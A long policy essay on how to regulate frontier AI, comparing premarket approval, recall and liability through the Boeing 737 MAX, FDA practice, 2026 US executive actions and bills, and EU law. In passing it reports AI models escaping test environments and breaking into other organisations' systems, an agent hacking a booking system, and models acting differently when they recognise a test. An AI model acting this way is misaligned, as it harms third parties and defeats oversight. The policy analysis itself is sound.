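In October 2018 a faulty sensor led MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, to force a Lion Air flight into the sea, killing 189 people. The FAA calculated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It sent pilots instructions but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so.

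The aircraft did not carry American passengers again for more than 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, and pilots can override it. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose such systems to the FAA, gave the FAA more control over which of their employees check designs on its behalf, and prohibited managers from interfering with those employees. But it still let the FAA delegate checks to manufacturers. The acting head of the FAA had told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

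### Recall as a weaker power

American carmakers can sell a new car model without government approval if they certify that it meets federal standards, and a regulator can order a recall if it proves unsafe. This avoids delay, but people may die before the regulator acts. Takata airbags, which could explode and spray metal fragments, had killed American drivers by 2009, but the national recall came only in 2015. The airbags have killed at least 28 people in the United States.

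Recalling an AI model can be much faster if the developer runs it on its own servers and can switch it off in minutes. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress proposed in July 2026, would require large developers to build that ability and would fine them up to $20 million a day for violations. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, objects that a kill switch would not have fixed the careless containment behind the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Recall is a reasonable answer to much of the harm that is spread across many incidents, but it would help with a single catastrophe only if a near miss came first and somebody acted on it. Regulators may not act even on a more serious warning, as when the FAA did not ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash in October 2018.

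### Is there a fixed product to approve?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system that requires experiments and makes a government licence depend on them. They conclude that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can list the possible harms in advance, and many parties train, adapt and deploy a model. They think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation might overcome some of these problems.

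Every bottle of a drug contains the same ingredients, but a developer can retrain an AI model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to new tools. The 737 MAX shows the danger of assuming that a modified product needs only a limited review. One solution is to approve a model together with its safeguards and require a new review after any important change. Anthropic (2026) suggests a workable definition of such a change in its *Advanced AI Framework*, although there it determines when a developer would publish new test results, not when a model would need approval. The definition covers a model becoming materially more capable in a dangerous field, or its developer weakening its safeguards. Approving a model together with its safeguards would not work for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards, so a regulator would have to judge those models as if they had none.

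### What if the tests are inconclusive?

The limits of testing weaken the case for approval less than they seem to. No feasible number of tests can show that a catastrophe is rare enough, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. But an approval requirement also puts the burden of proof on the maker, which is most useful when nobody understands the danger well. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept thalidomide off the US market without knowing that it caused birth defects, because the company had to supply convincing evidence of safety and she could refuse approval until it did.

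A drug company whose evidence falls short can eventually run a better trial. If no AI developer could ever meet the standard, requiring approval would amount to a ban. To avoid that, the regulator would have to decide what weaker evidence to accept, such as a demonstration that a model cannot carry out the hardest steps in making a biological weapon, or that several independent safeguards would have to fail at once before it could cause severe harm. These decisions would involve a good deal of judgement, so the regulator's expertise and independence would matter even more than they do for drugs.

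### Who would do the checking?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main AI testing office outside the intelligence agencies. A bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in draft in June 2026 would give it $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts more, as Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. CAISI would license private organisations to check each large developer twice a year. This is a sensible way to get expertise the government lacks, but organisations that depend on developers for their fees might be too lenient. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

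Another approach is to put outside evaluators inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations will publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

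This arrangement is almost the reverse of the one at Boeing, where the company's employees worked for the regulator. An embedded evaluator might have learned about the test pilot's ten seconds, which the FAA's engineers did not learn about. But the developers chose these evaluators and can presumably end the arrangements, and the evaluators cannot stop a release. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, told a Senate hearing that embedded evaluations should be compulsory during development and internal use (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Bank examiners are backed by an agency with legal powers, and AI evaluators would need similar backing to prevent a catastrophe that the company was willing to risk.

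### Should approval begin before release?

The Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into a nonpublic portal of Australia's Medicare system. Approval at release would not have prevented any of these incidents. Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover what developers do with models internally.

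Drug and aircraft regulators also oversee testing. The American children harmed by thalidomide were victims of a supposed trial, and Congress responded by requiring companies to submit their plans before testing drugs on people. An aircraft manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it flies a prototype. A regulator could likewise require AI developers to get permission before they switch off a model's safeguards and tell it to hack. The regulator would inspect the test environment, which is much easier to assess than the model. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed an outsider to agree that its test environment was secure before it ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

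*Certified Safe* (2024) goes further and proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment. The first approval has a clear weakness, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until the developer has trained it. But a regulator could still check the company's security against theft, its plans for testing during training, and the results that would make it stop training. Those checks would be valuable because a finished model can be stolen or escape before the company applies to release it.

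### What the American government did in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review, in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days, but Trump dropped it after companies complained. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also selects models for review by their hacking ability, so a model unusually good at biology but not at hacking could fall outside the review. The administration has since finalised the details, according to CBS News.

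On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration took a much more forceful step when the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released the models only that week, and it said the only way to comply was to suspend them for everyone (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026)). Amazon and other companies had warned officials that users could get past the models' safeguards, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions. In late June OpenAI also temporarily limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved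 customers, as The Journal (2026) reported.

The June ban showed that the government can stop a model within hours. But the government had published no standard for Anthropic to meet beforehand, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called its use of export-control law unprecedented. The newsletter Out of Control opposes an FDA-style licence for AI, but its *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* argues that unexplained bans are worse because no company can plan for them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out allied countries' safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone needs. Both criticisms are fair. Under an approval system, the government would have had to state in advance how hard a safeguard must be to defeat.

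On 29 September the administration returned to voluntary measures. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's executive order of the same day only told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

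A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. A developer would have to take part in the testing to deploy an advanced system, but the system would not have to pass. The bill would therefore give the government evidence without the power to act on it, although Congress could add that power later.

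### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic confirmed this, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

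The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for an order, which would last 45 days at first. Outside evaluators would assess models every 180 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). They would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment (Tech Times UK, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Bill*). If the danger arose just after an assessment, they might not report it for six months.

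This is close to the opposite of premarket approval, because the government would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Kelsey could not have stopped thalidomide under such a rule. The model in the running example, with its 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, would probably not qualify as an imminent risk. The government might be unable to block it even if the chance were 1 in 100.

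Hashim (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*) also objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer but not the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would prevent other federal agencies and the states from suspending a model on these grounds, so he thinks it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

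Anthropic has good reason to fear arbitrary decisions after what happened in June. But the framework it published that month had offered a better safeguard. One option in it would let an agency seek a ban on further releases if a developer had not completed its evaluations, or if the evaluator had not had enough time or access. The agency could not act on its own opinion of the risk, would have to treat all developers alike, and might have to go through a court. This would limit officials' discretion and still leave the developer responsible for producing the evidence.

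### Delay, capture, small companies and China

A standard FDA review takes ten months or more. Anthropic released a preview of Mythos in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June, so a review of that length would often finish after the model was out of date. Even a short delay can be expensive. If a new model were worth $5 billion a year more to society than the one it replaces, holding it back for 90 days would cost about $1.2 billion, and for 30 days about $400 million. A review that removed all the risk in the running example over two years of use would be worth only $200 million. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the review would be worth $2 billion, enough to justify either delay. Requiring approval therefore makes sense if a model might be considerably more dangerous than the one in the example, or if evaluators do most of their work while the developer is still building the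 model.

Critics also expect capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The FAA's deference to Boeing shows that capture can happen even when a failure kills hundreds of people. But the usual alternative, letting companies check themselves as they do under the September accord, gives them even more influence over the result. Assigning evaluators at random and publishing the reasons for each decision would reduce the danger but not remove it.

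An expensive approval process could also protect the largest developers from new competitors. A $50 million approval would take a tenth of the yearly revenue of a company earning $500 million but would be trivial for Google. Anthropic would exempt developers with less than $500 million in yearly AI revenue unless they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This is a good way to protect small companies as long as only rich ones can train dangerous models. But Anthropic expects training such models to take less computing power over time. A threshold based on what a model can do would then be safer, though some small companies would have to pay for reviews.

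The most politically influential objection is that requiring approval would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Newsday reported that Trump cancelled the first signing of his June order because he did not want to endanger the American lead. Several Republican senators made the same argument at the September hearing. A review before release would reduce that lead less than they fear, because the developer could keep using the model internally and start training the next one. Requiring approval before training or internal use would slow American research more directly, but it is the version that would have addressed the Hugging Face break-in. Some of its requirements would also protect the lead, since a developer with better security is less likely to have its models stolen. The United States could require Chinese developers to obtain approval before selling their models to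 Americans, as foreign drug companies must, but it could not stop people elsewhere from downloading an open-weight model that American regulators had rejected.

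## How does European Union law combine safety rules with liability for AI?

The European Union deals with AI accidents mainly through two laws passed in 2024. The AI Act sets safety rules and, as a regulation, applies directly in all 27 member states. The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software. Because it is a directive, it takes effect through national law, which each state has until 9 December 2026 to pass. The two laws are connected because breaking a safety rule can make a company easier to sue.

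### Safety rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems the way European law already regulates machinery and medical devices. Manufacturers check that a product meets the legal requirements, document the check and start selling, and inspectors can examine the product later. High-risk systems include safety components of products that already need an outside check, such as lifts, and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, policing and keeping the electricity supply safe.

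The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, build in logging and human oversight, and protect it against attack. Before selling the system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition may need an outside assessor. Other makers assess their own systems, so this check is much weaker than the approval a new drug needs.

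Most of these rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the duties of general-purpose model developers stayed on schedule.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
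|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private power company could therefore install an AI control system in November 2027 and run it for years without it ever having to meet the new requirements. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption ends in August 2030.

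### Duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including with deliberate attacks, to assess and reduce its systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect it from theft. These duties are the most relevant to a catastrophe, but the Act does not specify how much testing or protection is enough.

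A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signatories agree to examine the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. They also agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and to send the European Commission a report on each model by the time they release it. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, they must report it within two days of finding out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

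Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. But the European Parliament and Council note that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission could still find that a developer broke the law despite following the code.

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments strengthened the AI Office's powers over services that a developer builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Inspectors can enter the company's premises and copy its records, and the office can impose daily penalties on a company that resists. However, inspectors can enter only premises in the EU, and most frontier developers work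 mainly in California.

The Act also largely exempts testing before release, so it would probably have imposed few requirements on the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Signatories of the code do, however, accept some duties while a model is still in development.

### What the liability directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault, but the victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, while American courts remain divided on the question. It treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

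Information is not a product, however. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though one of its columns wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. AI developers may make the same argument about a chatbot's answers. It would be harder to make about an agent that carries out an attack itself, because the software then does more than inform.

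A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, its cybersecurity, and any ability to keep learning after sale. The European Parliament and Council add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A warning does not excuse an otherwise defective product. A later update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so developers can fix a model without admitting liability.

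Victims can sue the maker of the finished product, the maker of a defective component, or anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market. If several companies are liable, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint such a representative, which should give victims someone to sue in Europe. However, the representative may not have much money.

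### Open-source models

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model and a company builds it into a medical app, the company, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. But if a criminal downloads the model and uses it directly, the victims have no such company to sue.

The law is less clear when a commercial developer gives away its model's weights. Supplying a product free of charge can still be a commercial activity, and a developer may publish a model to attract customers for its other services. Some open-weight licences also restrict what users may do, so those models may not qualify as open-source. Courts will have to decide both points. The AI Act, by contrast, does not exempt open-source developers from the duties for models with systemic risk.

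### Which countries are ready?

The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Models released before then remain under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. A substantial modification, including one made by an update, brings an older model under the new rules.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary laws by August 2026, while twelve other states had drafts. Germany's parliament approved its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), bringing the total to at least four of the 27 member states, and others may have followed during the autumn. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

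In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state. Baird (2026) expects the late countries mostly to copy the directive's text, so the delay may matter more than any difference in the rules.

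### Help with proof

Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. This is a large change in countries where defendants have rarely had to hand over internal documents.

The court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. The defendant can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

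Article 10 goes further in complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult, requiring the claimant to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a victim who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

In the railway attack, there was a 67 per cent chance that the model's help made the difference, which would be enough in an American court. A German judge normally has to be fully convinced, so the same families could lose under the ordinary rule and win under Article 10. If the figure were 33 per cent, as in the weaker version of that case, a court probably would not call the link likely.

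The presumption that a product is defective if it breaches safety requirements is the main link with the AI Act. If the maker of a high-risk grid controller left out the required logging, victims of a malfunction could rely on that breach, and the maker would have to show that the controller was not defective. The 2026 amendments postponed the logging rule until December 2027, which also delays this help for victims. A breach of Article 55 is less certain to trigger the presumption, because that article regulates what a developer does and sets no precise standard for the model.

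Complying with the AI Act does not protect a developer from lawsuits, except in the unusual case where the legal requirement itself caused the defect. European law therefore meets Weil's main condition for supporting safety rules, that they not displace tort claims.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence law. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

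The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, sometimes before a lawsuit began. If a company carelessly trained an AI system, for example, and the system then made a harmful decision, the court would also have presumed that the carelessness influenced the decision, as long as this was reasonably likely. The victim would still have had to prove the carelessness and show that the decision caused the damage.

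Businesses lost the most when the Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, because it covered companies as well as individuals, and companies cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. The proposal would also have helped people claim for losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as discrimination, where national law allowed it. It did not include strict liability, but it would have required the Commission to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance within five years, which no current law requires for AI.

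### A blackout in January 2028

Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model released in 2027 to break into the control systems of a European power grid. He gets past the model's safeguards with a trick that other users have already published. Ten million people lose power for five days in freezing weather, at a total cost of €20 billion.

| Loss | Amount | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
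| Deaths and injuries | €400 million | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| Spoiled food and burst pipes in 4 million homes | €600 million | Yes |
| Damaged transformers and factory machinery | €2 billion | No, because it is business property |
| Lost business income | €17 billion | No, because it is purely economic loss |

Only 5 per cent of the loss falls within the directive. The households lost €150 each on average. The 1985 directive would have excluded claims that small because it covered property damage only above €500. Few families would sue over €150, but a consumer organisation could bring one action for all the households. People could claim the cost of restoring lost private files, but a company could not claim for lost customer records.

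Businesses would have to rely on national negligence law, which varies. German courts have let a poultry farmer recover the value of eggs that spoiled when somebody cut his power, but they generally refuse to compensate a factory that only lost production. French law has no general rule against recovering purely economic loss, but the factory would still have to prove fault and a direct causal link.

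### Does the attacker's crime defeat the claim?

Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. That example fits the grid's control software better than the AI model. If the software had a vulnerability that its maker should have fixed, the maker could be liable for all the covered damage, however much the attacker was to blame.

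The AI developer has a better defence, because the victims must first show that the model was defective. The European Parliament and Council explain foreseeable use by referring to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and attacking a power grid is not lawful. The victims' best reply is that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety the law requires. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer to reduce systemic risks, and the developer had not blocked a published trick. That seems a reasonable argument, but no court has ruled on it.

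The high-risk rules cover AI that the grid operator uses to keep the power supply safe. The attacker's model was never meant for that, so the rules would not help the victims against its developer. If the operator's own AI controller had malfunctioned and caused the same blackout, the victims would have had a much simpler case against the controller's maker.

Victims would also need to know which model the attacker used. The directive requires disclosure only from a defendant who already faces a plausible claim, so victims could not use it to search every frontier developer's records. If a rival's model would have helped the attacker just as much, the developer could still argue that the defect in its own model made no difference.

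### Could the developer say the defect was undiscoverable?

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. A developer that still controls the product after release must also take account of what people learn later. In the blackout, the trick was publicly known and the developer was still running the model on its own servers, so the defence should fail.

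The developer would have a stronger case if the criminal had invented the trick himself. An English court faced a similar problem in 2001, in a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus but had no test to identify the infected bags. The court, applying the 1985 directive, rejected the defence because the general risk was known. By that reasoning, a developer that knows its safeguards can be beaten could not escape liability merely because nobody had found this particular way to beat them. But EU courts do not have to follow that judgment and could define the defect more narrowly. The developer of an open-weight model could also argue that its control ended when it published the weights, so later discoveries should not count.

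Member states can remove the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it for most products, according to Reed Smith. A member state could also exclude it for frontier models alone, if it could justify this in the public interest and notified the Commission first. This would be worth doing, because the defence helps developers most when nobody has yet done the research that would reveal the danger.

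### How far the directive reaches catastrophes

A company is not liable under the directive if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If agents escaped from a test in California and caused the blackout, the victims would probably have no claim under the directive, even if the developer ran the test carelessly. A developer would have a similar defence if thieves stole an unreleased model. National negligence law could still apply, but without the directive's presumptions.

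For released products, Article 15 of the new directive forbids countries from capping a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. The 1985 directive allowed such caps, and Germany set its cap at €85 million, which would have left most of the €400 million in the blackout unpaid. The ban also rules out the limited liability that Trout proposes, at least for claims under the directive. The directive leaves nuclear accidents to the international nuclear conventions, which provide for exclusive liability and compulsory insurance. AI has no comparable scheme. Countries may, but need not, set up funds for victims of insolvent companies, and the directive does not require developers to insure.

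This leaves the developer's expected liability too small to justify the precaution in the running example, where spending $50 million a year would remove a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of $1 trillion in harm. If the catastrophe were a cyberattack with losses in the same proportions as the blackout, victims could claim only $50 billion under the directive, so the developer's expected liability would be $5 million a year. An engineered pandemic would mostly cause deaths and illness, which the directive covers without limit, but a developer worth $100 billion could pay no more than that, so its expected liability would be at most $10 million a year.

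A fine under the AI Act could do more, because it does not depend on an accident. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion for failing to reduce a systemic risk. If it expected a 1-in-30 chance each year of the maximum fine, the $50 million precaution would be worth taking. The AI Office would need enough expertise to notice that the precaution was missing, and would have to be willing to impose a very large fine before anyone was hurt.

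## What do American laws and bills demand of frontier AI developers?

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state's law lets victims sue over a breach. Members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from strict liability for catastrophes to immunity for developers who publish information about their models.

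The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that it would work better than new rules. On 9 October 2026 the administration's AI task force told companies that they must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and threatened unspecified consequences. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for this purpose.

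### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, to undergo outside audits, and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

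A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

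- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The poison-gas attack in the railway station would meet this definition. A faulty medical model that killed 60 hospital patients by giving them the wrong dose probably would not, because the death toll is high enough but the cause is not on the list. A model's attack on a power grid might also fall outside the definition if a hacker closely directed it, since a human would be overseeing the model. Harm spread across separate incidents doesn't count, however many people it kills, unless more than 50 people die or are seriously injured in one of them.

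Large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing these risks. The plan has to cover security against theft and the dangers of using models inside the company. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who warn about catastrophic risks can sue if the company retaliates.

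Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million for each violation. Victims can still bring ordinary tort claims, and a published plan may help them show what the developer knew. If a developer promised the $50 million precaution in the running example and then skipped it, the maximum fine for one violation would be only 2 per cent of what it saved in a year. The developer could also avoid the fine by leaving the precaution out of its plan, since SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety.

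### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. An earlier version set the first threshold at 100 people.

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Victims will have no right to sue under the Act.

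Illinois legislators went further with SB 315, which requires outside audits. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as the only one of the three state laws that requires them, and in June the firm expected Governor JB Pritzker to sign it soon. Audits would partly fix the weakness in California's approach, because someone other than the developer would check whether the developer had followed its plan.

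The 50-person threshold has since reached Congress. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, attributes it to Anthropic's draft bill, but California had adopted it a year earlier. Its effect depends on the law. In SB 53 it determines which risks developers must study, so a low threshold adds little to their burden. In Anthropic's draft it limits when the government can block a model, and in a liability law it would determine which victims get paid.

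### Strict liability above a threshold

People who want to widen liability disagree about whether developers should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes this as a core dispute and gives the example of an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

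The Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability, but only for catastrophes. Under the model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a frontier developer would be liable if its model caused any of the following, either in one event or over 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths;
- more than 500 serious injuries;
- at least $1 billion in property damage;
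- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective or the developer careless. The developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own, and could not use contracts to pass the cost to its customers. Deployers, users and universities would be exempt.

The 12-month rule broadens the bill. A chatbot fault that killed about 100 scattered users a year would just qualify. But a family that sued after the fortieth death would not know whether strict liability would apply, and the developer would have good reason to dispute each death near the threshold. The fitness class would not qualify, and the Hugging Face break-in would qualify only if a court considered it a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

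The bill would help the families in the railway case because they would no longer have to identify a missing precaution. They would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths, which is the hardest part of their case. The bill would also do little about developers that cannot pay damages. Its key provisions do not include compulsory insurance, so in the running example a developer worth $100 billion would still have an expected liability of only $10 million a year.

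A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if somebody else had modified the model. If the model in the running example were open-weight and the risk stayed the same, the expected harm over that period would be $500 million, of which the developer could expect to pay about $50 million. That might persuade a company that earns nothing from downloads to keep its weights private. The time limit makes some sense if newer models soon become more dangerous than the old one, but copies of the old model would still work after the five years.

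### Liability for defects and reckless agents

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim for AI, settling the argument over whether an AI model is a product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* dates the bill's introduction to 29 September 2025. The bill sets no minimum level of harm, so it would cover an injury to one user as well as a catastrophe. Victims could sue over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect.

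The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* defines AI very broadly. The definition includes software that uses statistical models or "other algorithmic or computational methods" to help make predictions or decisions, so a court could apply it to a great deal of ordinary software.

Unusually, the bill lets a victim hold the deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A hospital that used a foreign developer's model might have to pay for a design defect it could not have found. This would give hospitals a reason to choose developers with enough money or insurance. But it would be hard on small deployers, and few of them could pay much after a catastrophe.

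The AI LEAD Act would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterward. That could help earlier victims, but it cannot change how careful developers were at the time, and developers would probably challenge it as unfair.

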